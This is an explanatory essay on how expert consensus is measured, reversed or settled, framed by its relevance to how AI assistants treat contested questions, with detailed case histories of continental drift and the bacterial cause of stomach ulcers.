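# When Settled Consensus Is Overturned and Contested Views Become Settled: The Historical Record and What It Implies for AI Systems

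## What is a settled consensus, and what counts as overturning one?

An expert consensus is agreement among nearly all of the people competent to judge a claim. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, geology or the climate rests on such agreement, because few people can check the evidence themselves. Some consensus views have turned out to be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists were sure that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists today hold that no such substance exists. Ideas that many experts rejected have also become consensus. Many geologists once dismissed the idea that continents move, which geologists now teach as fact.

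This record matters for AI assistants, which must either answer plainly or lay out several views when someone asks whether vaccines are safe or whether eating meat is wrong. The choice usually depends on whether a consensus exists. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes language models (the programs behind these assistants) as a routine first source on contested scientific topics. The three models it tested did not shift to false balance on climate change, vaccines or evolution when users voiced scepticism. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models almost never gave balanced answers, but they tended to avoid a direct yes or no on LGBT rights and abortion. So models already treat some questions as closed and others as open, and their developers write rules for how they should do this.

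Teachers have argued about the same choice for longer. Diana Hess, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Kappan in 2017 that an issue is settled when there is broad agreement that a particular decision is well warranted, and open when it is a matter of live controversy. She considers it a mistake to have students debate whether humans are changing the climate, or to teach single-payer health care as though it had one right answer.

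The philosopher Michael Hand's "epistemic criterion" depends on the arguments rather than on how many people accept them. As the study guide *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026) summarises it, an issue is controversial only if both sides can defend their views rationally. A rival "political criterion" makes a moral question controversial when the public values of the state, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn the conduct at issue. Hand defended the epistemic criterion again in *Revisited* (2026). The epistemic criterion works well for people who can assess the arguments, but anyone who can't still has to ask what the experts think and how many of them think it.

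### Terms

"Consensus" means little without a stated measure. For human-caused global warming, *Consensus on consensus* (2016), by John Cook and colleagues, brought together six independent studies that put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90 to 100%. A claim is *settled* when the relevant experts treat it as no longer needing argument, as physicians do with the bacterial cause of tuberculosis. For a moral claim, the relevant group is the society concerned, and few societies today would reopen the question of whether slavery is wrong. A claim is *contested* when a substantial share of the relevant group disputes it, as doctors have long disputed routine mammograms for women in their forties.

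Three kinds of change connect these states. In a *reversal*, a claim goes from being generally accepted as true to being generally accepted as false. One example is the claim that the aether exists. Charles Mann, in Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* (2025), dates the start of that reversal to 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the aether and found no trace.

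In *erosion*, a settled claim becomes contested, and no new agreement has yet replaced it. Physicists who study superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, once mostly favoured a single mechanism, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes how that view lost its early dominance and the field split among competing hypotheses. Reversal requires agreement that the old view is false, so doubt alone counts only as erosion, though the two are easy to confuse.

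*Settling* is the reverse process, in which a contested view becomes settled. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* gives the example of continental drift, which began as speculation, became a solid theory, and was then accepted as fact.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster who is "90% sure" of each of a hundred claims gets about ninety of them right.

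### Reversal or refinement?

Some of the most famous "overturned" theories were never reversed. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), described science as long periods of agreement broken by revolutions, and doubted that the revolutions bring anyone closer to the truth. The physicist Steven Weinberg disputed this in The New York Review of Books in 1998, with Newton as his main example. Einstein's relativity replaced Newton's mechanics as the best account of motion, yet physicists still teach Newtonian mechanics first and use it where it is accurate enough. Nobody does that with Aristotle's theory of motion or with phlogiston, the supposed element of fire, both of which are simply false.

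Weinberg explains the difference by dividing a physical theory into two parts. The "hard" part is the equations and an understanding of what their symbols mean in practice and which phenomena the equations cover. The "soft" part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain to themselves why the equations work. Later physicists may throw out the picture, but they keep the equations and learn more exactly when those equations are a good approximation.

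Kuhn answered that today's Newtonian mechanics is a different theory from the old one, because physicists now know that it is approximate and earlier physicists did not. Weinberg thought this a remarkably weak defence. Weinberg seems right for counting failures, since astronomers used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's orbit in 1846 and found the planet there. But Kuhn's point has some force for judging confidence, because a physicist in 1846 who thought the equations were exact at any speed was mistaken, however good the predictions were.

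A *refinement* keeps the old claim as an approximation within limits that people now understand better. Isaac Asimov used the shape of the Earth as an example, in a passage quoted in a Scientific American column. He argued that the Earth is neither flat nor a perfect sphere, but that anyone who thinks those two errors are equally bad is more wrong than the people who made them.

One episode can contain both kinds of change. James Clerk Maxwell based his theory of electricity and magnetism on the idea of an aether under tension. Physicists later reversed their view of the aether but kept Maxwell's equations. Whether the consensus was overturned depends on whether one means the belief in the aether or the equations.

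### Four things experts can agree on

Experts can agree on an empirical claim (this vaccine is safe), a classification (Pluto is not a planet), a practical recommendation (start mammograms at 40) or a moral judgement (parents owe it to other people's children to vaccinate their own). These kinds of consensus change for different reasons. Better evidence can show that an empirical claim is false. Astronomers took Pluto off the list of planets because they had redefined "planet", not because they had found an error in its measured orbit.

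Experts can reverse a recommendation with little new evidence. In Mann's account of the mammogram dispute, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert board that advises the federal government, recommended in 2009 against routine screening for women in their forties, then recommended it in 2024, though the data had changed little. Eight large trials showed a big benefit for a small number of women and some harm to a much larger number, and people can accept those figures but disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

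People who communicate science often mix these kinds together. Landrum and Slater's *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* lists messages that other researchers have tested on the public. One was that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, and another was that 90% agree that all parents should be required to vaccinate their children. Medical training equips someone to judge the first claim fully but the second only in part, because the second also depends on how much weight to give parental choice.

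A message as short as "eat less fat" can carry all four kinds at once:

| Kind of agreement | What "eat less fat" can mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical claim | People who cut down on fat have fewer heart attacks | Good trials that find no such effect |
| Classification | Fats form one group, and people should limit them together | Reasons to separate some fats from others |
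| Practical recommendation | Healthy adults should keep fat below a set share of their calories | Signs that people replace the fat with something no better |
| Moral judgement | Governments ought to advise everyone before the proof is complete | An argument about whose risks and choices matter, which no trial can decide |

Someone can accept any row and reject the one below it. A finding against one row also does not settle the others, so "the experts were wrong about fat" is too vague to check.

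### How to measure agreement

The obvious way to measure consensus is to ask scientists. In June 2023 Vickers, Adamo and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate the statement that science has put the viral cause of COVID-19 beyond reasonable doubt (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, 2024). About a third replied, a high rate for this kind of survey, and 93.2% of the 6,807 respondents agreed. That is oddly low for a claim this secure, and it is below the 95% that *What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022) treats as one mark of a claim that will last.

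Lack of expertise does not seem to explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed. Wording explains some of it. Only 78% agreed at Argentina's national research council, but when the team later gave scientists there a version without the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", more than 99% agreed. Timing also mattered, since overall agreement was 95.2% halfway through the survey and fell as slower respondents answered. The percentage depends too on how analysts convert answers from a five-point scale, and they can reasonably differ over whether to drop the neutral answers or give extra weight to the strong ones. Vickers and colleagues conclude that readers can learn little from a single agreement score. They would use a claim like this one as a baseline, put other claims to scientists in the same way, and compare the results, so that about 93% agreement would indicate a solid consensus.

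The choice of whom to ask can change the number much more. Skeptical Science's *It's settled* breaks down a 2009 survey on human-caused warming by profession: 47% of economic geologists agreed, as did 64% of meteorologists, 82% of all Earth scientists and 97% of publishing climate scientists. Someone has to decide who is competent to judge, and a partisan can choose the group that gives the convenient answer. The number of names on a list of dissenters also means little without knowing the group they come from. On a loose definition the world has at least 10 million scientists, so a petition with 1,000 names is compatible with 99.99% agreement, as Vickers and colleagues calculate, but 500 dissenters within the relevant specialism could be a serious matter. In one study that Landrum and Slater describe, members of the public thought on average that only 62% of scientists would have to agree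 for a consensus to exist.

A researcher can also read what experts publish. Cook and colleagues had earlier examined 11,944 abstracts on climate, of which 4,014 took a position on the cause of recent warming, and 97% of those endorsed a human cause. The economist Richard Tol objected to the figure, at one point counting abstracts that took no position as non-endorsements, which would cut it to about a third. Cook and colleagues replied that by the same rule there would be no consensus on plate tectonics. The reply is convincing, but it also shows a weakness of the method, since authors stop stating a claim once it is settled.

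An analyst can avoid having to classify each paper's position by mapping which papers cite which, as the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman did. But scientists also cite what is famous or fashionable, and the resulting map still needs interpreting. In the superconductivity study, language models traced beliefs and citations across a large literature, yet the co-authors found it hard to agree completely on how to read it. Relying on one well-chosen paper is also risky. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), language models that judged claims from a single expert-selected abstract matched the verdict based on the wider evidence only 60.3% of the time.

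Textbooks are the closest thing to a record of what a field treats as settled, because they state without argument what their authors think needs no defence. But they change slowly and are poor guides to the field's past. Weinberg admits that he misread Max Planck's early work on the quantum because he assumed Planck thought about it the way later textbooks present it. For a historical case, the useful textbooks are the ones students were reading at the time.

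Official statements and guidelines are the easiest evidence of consensus to find and perhaps the easiest to read too much into, because a committee can publish a single position that some of its members doubt. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, describes a group of scientists who had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation and weighed the authority of a joint position against an accurate report of their differences. *Minority Reports Registering Dissent in Science* (2023), by Haixin Dang, recommends that divided groups publish the minority's reasons alongside the majority's.

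An institution can also endorse a position that its own expert review did not support. In 1997 a consensus conference of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the data did not support mammograms for women under 50. Congress then voted 98–0 to order the National Cancer Institute to endorse such mammograms, and the institute complied. Anyone counting endorsements afterwards would have found more agreement than the conference did.

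Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* (2021) that even real unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and the other 49 go along with them without examining the evidence. The count is 100 to 0, but it reflects the judgement of only 51 people. Deference on that scale is a poor explanation of a 97–3 split, because the last three would probably have deferred too. Dellsén's cautionary example is N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced in the early twentieth century and that several other French physicists then reported seeing.

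Dellsén does not extend the argument to matters on which experts could hardly be wrong by now, such as the rough shape of the Earth. The argument also applies only when the dissenters belong to the field and formed their views independently. If three sceptics out of 100 experts were paid by industry, their dissent would not be evidence that the other 97 think independently.

Hawks reports in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, wants policymakers to speak of a "convergence of evidence" from independent lines of inquiry rather than of how many experts agree. Thorp's phrase better describes why agreement deserves trust, but it doesn't help outsiders much, because they still have to ask the experts whether the evidence has converged.

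### Five questions for every case

Whether a consensus was settled or overturned depends heavily on how the claim is worded and who is counted, so we need to ask the same five questions about each historical case. The World Health Organization's (WHO) early position on COVID-19, which Mann also recounts, is a small case to test them on.

1. *What exactly was claimed?* In March 2020 the WHO announced as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. A classification lay underneath. Infectious-disease specialists sorted particles by size, called those above about five microns "droplets", and assumed that droplets could not travel far.
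2. *Who agreed, by what measure?* The WHO and other public health bodies did, by official statement. Air-pollution specialists, including some inside those bodies, were astonished, so it is doubtful that a consensus of the competent people ever existed.
3. *What evidence was there at the time?* Air-pollution researchers already knew that large particles of soot can drift for miles. A WHO advisory group looked at the case for airborne spread and judged it weak.
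4. *Who dissented?* Lidia Morawska, an aerosol specialist in Brisbane, contacted the WHO within days, together with a group of aerosol researchers and ventilation engineers.
5. *What changed minds?* Reports of airborne transmission piled up, and the WHO gave ground in stages between July 2020 and December 2021. Mann thinks that public pressure to sound definite had made the agency dig in, on a question that scientists would otherwise have argued out in the ordinary way.

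## Why did geologists reject continental drift for decades, and what changed their minds?

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who had been reading geology seriously for about four months, told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that continents move. He proposed that today's continents are fragments of one ancestral landmass, which geologists now call Pangaea. The pieces had drifted apart since the time of the dinosaurs, and the Atlantic and Indian oceans had opened between them while the Pacific shrank. Some European and South African geologists embraced the idea. Most American geologists rejected it, and many called it unscientific, until magnetic surveys of the ocean floor changed their minds in the late 1960s.

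### Wegener's case

Wegener got the idea of continental drift from an atlas that his office mate received for Christmas in 1910. The east coast of South America looked as if it would fit against the west coast of Africa, and the fit improved when he matched the edges of the continental shelves instead of the shorelines. He did little more with the idea until the autumn of 1911, when he came across a survey of fossils common to Brazil and West Africa.

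Many fossils and rock formations matched across continents. Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory* names the plant *Glossopteris* and the mammal-like reptile *Lystrosaurus*, whose fossils are found across South America, Africa, Antarctica, India and Australia. Ancient mountain folds end at the coast of Newfoundland and point almost exactly toward similar folds in Ireland.

Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, thought Wegener's best argument came from ancient climates. About 300 million years ago, glaciers left rubble and scratched rock in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had never moved, there would have been ice at sea level near the equator while corals grew in Greenland (Krill, 2011, *The Chicanery of the Isthmian Links Model*). When Wegener moved the continents together, the glaciated areas formed a single region around a South Pole near the tip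 of Africa, no larger than the area ice covered in the recent ice ages.

Geologists already explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Wegener objected that a wide bridge of continental rock could no more sink to the ocean floor than an iceberg could. Gravity measurements had shown that continents are lighter than the material beneath them and float on it, a principle called *isostasy*. If the continents had once been joined and the land between them had not sunk, they must have moved apart.

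### The fixed Earth

The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought the Earth shrank and wrinkled like a drying apple as it cooled, causing parts of the continents to collapse and become ocean floor. James Dwight Dana, who wrote the main American textbook, also believed the Earth was shrinking, but he thought the continents and oceans had always been where they are now.

By Wegener's time, the theory that the Earth was shrinking faced serious objections. The historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that the folds in the Alps and Appalachians required an impossible amount of shrinkage. Isostasy also ruled out turning continents into ocean floor, and physicists had discovered that radioactive rocks produce heat, which undermined the assumption that the Earth was steadily cooling. In a 1921 letter that Oreskes quotes elsewhere, Reginald Daly of Harvard complained of a "bankruptcy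 in decent theories of mountain-building". So drift did not have to displace a successful theory. American geologists still believed that the continents were fixed, even though the theory behind that belief had failed.

### Who rejected drift, and where

On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed drift at a meeting in New York. The papers were published in 1928 as *Theory of continental drift*, by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis, Chamberlin and eleven others. Seven of the fourteen contributors argued against Wegener, and all seven were American. Five, including Wegener himself, favoured some form of continental movement, and the other two were in between.

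Charles Schuchert of Yale reported that fitting the Americas against Europe and Africa left gaps of up to 1,500 miles. He also found that the two sides shared no more than 5% of their fossil species, where a single landmass should have produced 50 to 75%. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago listed eighteen objections in five pages, mostly without evidence, and repeated a remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of geology. Joseph Singewald of Johns Hopkins thought drift had a good deal of evidence behind it, but that Wegener had argued as an advocate instead of testing the idea. Van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist who edited the volume and favoured drift, noted that most of the critics did not object in principle to continents moving, even on a large scale.

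Historians often treat this meeting as the moment when Americans turned against drift. Newman (1995) argues in *American Intransigence* that the meeting mattered far less than the 1928 volume, and that Schuchert and Bailey Willis of Stanford completed drift's defeat with a pair of coordinated articles in 1932. Willis proposed that the land bridges had been narrow strips of dense ocean rock that rose and later sank back. His proposal avoided Wegener's objection, and many geologists accepted it, though Oreskes points out that the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

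Krill shows that the two articles were inconsistent. Schuchert believed that the bridges had been wide and made of continental rock, which Willis considered physically impossible. Neither man mentioned the supposed bridge between North America and Europe, where the evidence was worst for Willis's isthmuses, because freshwater fish had crossed it and no river runs the length of an isthmus. Krill thinks they left it out on purpose. Schuchert knew about that bridge, because his textbook described it the next year, but this does not prove that the two men meant to mislead anyone.

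*The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (Carozzi, 1985) reports that opinion varied much more in continental Europe. Swiss geologists quickly adopted drift because it made sense of the Alps, as did Dutch geologists because it made sense of Indonesia. The Spanish favoured it and the Germans were divided. Most Italians rejected it, and so did the Belgians, who thought the Earth's present surface was too symmetrical to be the debris of a broken continent. The French preferred land bridges, probably in part because of politics. Le Vigouroux describes how Allied institutions boycotted German science after the First World War.

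British opinion was divided. *Nature* reviewed Wegener's book very favourably in 1922, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wrote that drift "explains nothing we wish to explain" (quoted in Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost*, 2015). In South Africa, Alexander du Toit became perhaps the theory's most committed supporter. He travelled to South America in 1923 to check whether its rocks matched Africa's, and found that they did. Few North American geologists worked in the southern hemisphere, and NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* suggests that drift addressed questions they were not asking. The rejection was therefore strongest in one country and probably would not pass a strict test of consensus.

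### Did drift fail because it lacked a mechanism?

The usual explanation is that Wegener could not say what moved the continents, and it is partly right. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, which were far too weak. Chester Longwell of Yale objected in the 1928 volume that geophysicists knew of only tiny horizontal forces on continents.

But Holmes soon proposed a much better mechanism. He argued that radioactive heat keeps the mantle, the thick layer of rock below the crust, slowly circulating. In his account, hot rock rises beneath the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways and drags the continents along, then sinks where the ocean is deepest. Critics objected that earthquake waves show the mantle is solid, but Holmes replied that rock can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a force that lasts for millions of years. He described the idea to Schuchert in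 1927 and offered a paper to the *American Journal of Science*, where Schuchert was an editor. Schuchert turned it down, so Holmes published it in Britain. Oreskes says that many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift, yet American opinion hardly changed.

Oreskes calls the usual explanation, that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, false. That seems slightly too strong for the years before Holmes, when even Daly, a supporter of drift, said the missing force was one reason geologists were cautious. But the lack of a mechanism cannot explain why the Swiss accepted drift and the Americans did not, since both had the same mechanisms to choose from. In the 1960s, geologists accepted plate tectonics, the modern successor to drift, as a description of how pieces of the Earth's surface move while they were still arguing about the forces. Krill blames a 1969 textbook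 for spreading the no-mechanism explanation. Its first author, Longwell, had read Holmes's letter to Schuchert in 1927.

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift because it clashed with three things they already believed.

- **How to do science.** Americans had learned to weigh several hypotheses against the evidence before settling on one. Wegener seemed to start with his theory and then look for support.
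- **Why mountains stand high.** In George Airy's version of isostasy, mountains stand high because the crust beneath them is thicker. In John Pratt's version, it is because the rock is less dense. American surveyors had used Pratt's version to predict gravity measurements across the country with great precision. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in places, which conflicted with Pratt.
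- **How to read the past.** Geologists inferred ancient climates by assuming that the past worked like the present, a principle called *uniformitarianism*. If drift had rearranged land and sea, tropical latitudes might not have had tropical animals, and the method looked less safe.

The second of these is the most convincing, because it gives Americans a specific technical reason that Europeans lacked. The first is harder to accept, since a rule about keeping several hypotheses alive should have made room for drift, which is roughly what van der Gracht was asking for. Krill offers a more personal explanation. American textbooks presented North America as the model continent, and drift would have made it one fragment among many and invalidated the maps of the ancient world on which Schuchert had built his reputation. All these explanations cover only American opinion, and the Belgians and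 Italians who rejected drift had their own reasons.

### Was it reasonable to reject drift in 1930?

Critics in 1930 had some good arguments. Wegener had relied on the claim that the rock beneath the oceans melts at a lower temperature than continental rock, which would have let continents push through it easily, but by 1929 laboratory work pointed the other way for most of the rocks concerned. He also thought that Greenland had separated from Europe so recently that the gap must still be growing by about two metres a year. An international programme that measured such changes from 1925 to 1933 found no clear movement, though its measurements were too imprecise to detect the real rate. Geologists had also reported glacial deposits near Boston from a time when Wegener's map placed Boston in the tropics. Wegener answered, correctly, that these would turn out to have some other explanation,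 but at the time this must have sounded like an excuse.

So a geologist in 1930 could reasonably have declined to accept drift, but it was much less reasonable to treat the question as closed. The fossils and glaciers needed some explanation, and the land bridges had serious physical problems and no independent evidence. American geologists held the land bridges to a lower standard than drift. Singewald's position, that drift was plausible but unproven, looks about right for the time. Willis's looks less reasonable, and he was still calling the theory "a fairytale" in 1944 (quoted in O'Hara 2018, *Continental Drift*).

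### The magnetic evidence

Many volcanic rocks contain minerals that line up with the Earth's magnetic field as the rock cools. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, so its tilt in an old rock shows how far from the equator the rock formed:

tan(tilt) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A tilt of 49° means a latitude of about 30°. A geophysicist can combine this latitude with the compass direction to work out where the magnetic pole appears to have been when the rock formed. Plotting these positions for rocks of different ages from one continent gives a *polar-wander path*.

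In the 1950s two British groups, under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, found that the magnetism in old rocks did not point to today's poles. Either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks from every continent would show the same path of the poles over time, but the paths for Europe and North America differed consistently. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* explains that the difference disappears if the two continents were once joined as Wegener had suggested, and this converted Runcorn to drift. Most geologists remained unconvinced. Few understood the methods, and the specialists disagreed among themselves, so it was easy to put off judgment.

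Echo sounding revealed that the mid-ocean ridges form a worldwide system. In a 1962 paper, Harry Hess of Princeton revived Holmes's idea of a circulating mantle and proposed that new ocean floor forms at the ridges, moves outwards and sinks into the mantle at deep trenches. Robert Dietz named this *seafloor spreading*. It removed one of the worst difficulties with Wegener's version, because the continents now moved with the ocean floor instead of ploughing through it.

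Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, then worked out how to test Hess's idea. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and after a reversal a compass needle would point south. If lava hardens at a ridge and moves away on both sides, it should record these reversals as stripes of rock with normal and reversed magnetism, parallel to the ridge. Vine (1966) compared the moving floor to a tape recorder. The stripes on one side should mirror those on the other, which would be a strange coincidence if they came merely from different kinds of rock.

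The most persuasive test came from magnetic measurements made by the American research ship *Eltanin* as it crossed the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published the results in 1966 in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*. In the profile from the ship's nineteenth voyage, known as Eltanin-19, the magnetic pattern was symmetrical out to nearly 500 km from the ridge. Malinverno notes that earlier work had shown such symmetry only to about 100 km, and that the pattern also appeared in profiles from two other voyages, hundreds of kilometres away. In 1968, *Marine magnetic anomalies, geomagnetic field reversals, and motions of the ocean floor*, by Heirtzler, Dickson and colleagues, showed the same symmetrical pattern in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian oceans.

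### From a stripe to a speed

The stripes also show how fast the floor moves. Suppose that the edge of a stripe lies 153 km from the ridge and marks a reversal 3.4 million years ago, figures chosen here to match the ridge that the *Eltanin* crossed. Then:

speed = 153 km ÷ 3.4 million years = 45 km per million years = 4.5 cm per year

Pitman and Heirtzler reported this rate, which is about as fast as fingernails grow. It covers only one side of the ridge. The other side moves away at the same speed, so the ocean widens by about 9 cm a year. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Discoverer of the "smoking gun" of seafloor spreading* gives 4.5 cm as the rate of widening, but the one-sided reading fits the data better. At 45 km per million years, the 500 km of matching stripes would take about 11 million years to form, and Lamont says that the record goes back more than 10 million.

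The same method shows that Wegener was right that the continents were separating but greatly overestimated Greenland's speed. *Spreading Rate Measurements*, a table from a 1968 paper by Xavier Le Pichon, lists 0.95 cm a year for the ridge between Greenland and Europe. Doubled, that is about 1.9 cm a year, roughly a hundredth of the two metres a year Wegener estimated.

### When opinion changed

The Inside Science guest columnist took introductory geology at an American university in the late 1950s. The course taught with complete assurance the old account of how continents formed, and never mentioned Wegener. In April 1967, a few months after the *Eltanin* results came out, geologists were split between those who found the evidence for drift "formidable" and those who did not yet think it amounted to proof, according to a report reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift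 began to gain acceptance*.

The split did not last long. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, showed that the movements could be described as rigid plates turning on a sphere. A 1971 introductory textbook already referred to the wide acceptance of drift, and Oreskes describes plate tectonics as the unifying theory of the earth sciences by the early 1970s. American geologists reversed their view in perhaps five years, after more than three decades of little change. In countries where geologists had argued about drift all along, the change was closer to settling a contested view.

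A few geologists never accepted continental drift. Arthur Meyerhoff, who once managed publications for the petroleum geologists' association that held the 1926 meeting, co-wrote a critique of plate tectonics in 1971. It relied largely on evidence from coal deposits and ancient glaciers, the kind Wegener had used to argue that continents move.

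## How did stomach ulcers come to be seen as an infection?

Gastroenterologists changed their minds about ulcers much faster than American geologists did about continental drift. A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. About one person in ten gets one. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed stomach acid, and many thought blaming bacteria was absurd. By 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was recommending antibiotics for every ulcer patient infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

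### The case for acid

In the early twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on stress and diet and prescribed bed rest and bland food, according to the National Institutes of Health panel report *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994). Later they blamed acid. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that a very acidic stomach alone could cause ulcers, and in the 1940s surgeons began to treat patients by cutting the vagus nerve, which stimulates acid production. Drugs that suppress acid, such as cimetidine (Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac), came next. Treatments that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to the physician Kimball Atwood in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*.

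This was good evidence that ulcers heal when there is less acid, but much weaker evidence that excess acid starts them. Thagard (1997) points out in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* that nobody knew why some people produced too much acid, and that ulcers commonly came back after treatment. Patients could take the drugs for years without being cured.

Stress was one possible answer to the first problem, since animals under stress secrete more acid. In 1934 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander proposed that ulcers came from suppressed wishes, such as a desire to be fed, and other researchers looked for an "ulcer personality". Ulcers became so common among troops in the Second World War that British doctors called them war ulcers. By about 1950 many researchers thought that ulcers had several causes. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes a theory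 from that year that treated an ulcer as an imbalance between the sum of a patient's risks and the patient's resistance. The risks included personality and upsetting events, but not bacteria. So there was firmer agreement on the treatment, which was to reduce acid, than on the cause.

### Why few people were looking for bacteria

Scientists had seen bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century, but most thought they were contaminants or had colonized tissue that was already damaged. Two early researchers blamed bacteria for ulcers, but they identified the wrong species, and others could not reproduce their results.

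In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported no resident bacteria. Palmer had used a stain that is unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria like *H. pylori*. Freedberg and Barron had earlier found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, warned about this staining problem, and recommended a silver stain. Palmer cited their paper but did not follow the advice.

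Researchers had already dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers when Palmer published his study, which gave them one more reason to ignore the theory. Many accounts say instead that the study ended the theory and set medicine back thirty years. Radomski and colleagues tested this claim by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer published. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea at any length, while 145 mentioned acid. The search covered one database and missed work in other languages, but the gap is so wide that a few missing papers would hardly matter.

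### Warren and Marshall

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria on a sample of inflamed stomach lining. He used a silver stain to see them better and found them in many more samples, usually from patients with this inflammation, called gastritis. Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined the work in 1981 when the head of gastroenterology suggested it.

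Between April and June 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren collected samples from 100 patients due for an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach through a flexible tube. Separate departments recorded the symptoms, the ulcers and the bacteria, and nobody saw a patient's full results until a statistician had them all. The laboratory also tried to grow the bacteria, but more than thirty attempts failed, partly because staff threw away plates that showed nothing after 48 hours. Over the Easter holiday they left one plate in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared.

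The statistics came back in October. Only people with gastritis had the bacteria, and all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. Warren and Marshall described the bacteria in two letters to *The Lancet* in 1983 and published the full study there in 1984. They wrote that the bacteria were probably a cause of ulcers, but that this kind of study could not prove it. The bacteria might instead thrive in stomachs that were already diseased.

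Marshall tried to settle that question in 1984 by swallowing a culture of the bacteria, after an endoscopy had found none in his stomach. About a week later he developed vomiting and foul breath, and samples taken after ten days showed gastritis and the bacteria. Thagard (1997) reports in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* that Marshall began taking an antibiotic on the fourteenth day and that his symptoms were gone within 24 hours, but writes in a companion paper that the gastritis cleared up by itself.

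The experiment had only one subject, but it showed that the bacteria can cause gastritis in a healthy person. It did not produce an ulcer, despite the title of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. Koch's postulates, the traditional test for whether a microbe causes a disease, require a researcher to find the microbe regularly in the diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease with that culture. Marshall's experiment was important because it met the last requirement for gastritis, though nobody had met it for ulcers.

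### The trials

Researchers could not ethically infect people to see whether they got ulcers, but they could clear the infection in people who already had ulcers. If the bacteria were harmless, killing them should not change how often the ulcers came back.

Marshall, Warren and seven colleagues ran the first large trial of this kind in Perth from 1985 to 1987 and published it in 1988. They randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to take either cimetidine or bismuth (a stomach remedy that also kills bacteria), together with either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Within a year the ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those who were not.

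The patients in this comparison who got rid of the infection may have differed from the others in other ways, because the researchers could randomly assign only the drugs, not whether the infection cleared. The most effective combination also contained bismuth, which critics thought might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining. Bismuth turns stools black, so patients could guess what they were taking.

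In *Effect of treatment of Helicobacter pylori infection* (1992), David Graham and colleagues in Houston followed 109 infected patients with recently healed ulcers for up to two years. Some had taken ranitidine alone, and others ranitidine with bismuth and two antibiotics. All 47 patients whose ulcers had healed on ranitidine alone were still infected, and Thagard gives their recurrence rate as 95%. Continued infection strongly predicted a new ulcer, but the antibiotic treatment contained bismuth too.

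In *Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole* (1993), an Austrian team led by Hentschel tested antibiotics without bismuth. They gave 104 infected patients with recurring duodenal ulcers either ranitidine alone or ranitidine plus amoxicillin and metronidazole. Thagard reports that ulcers recurred in 85% of the patients on ranitidine alone and in 2% of those who also took the antibiotics. These results made it very hard to credit bismuth with the cure.

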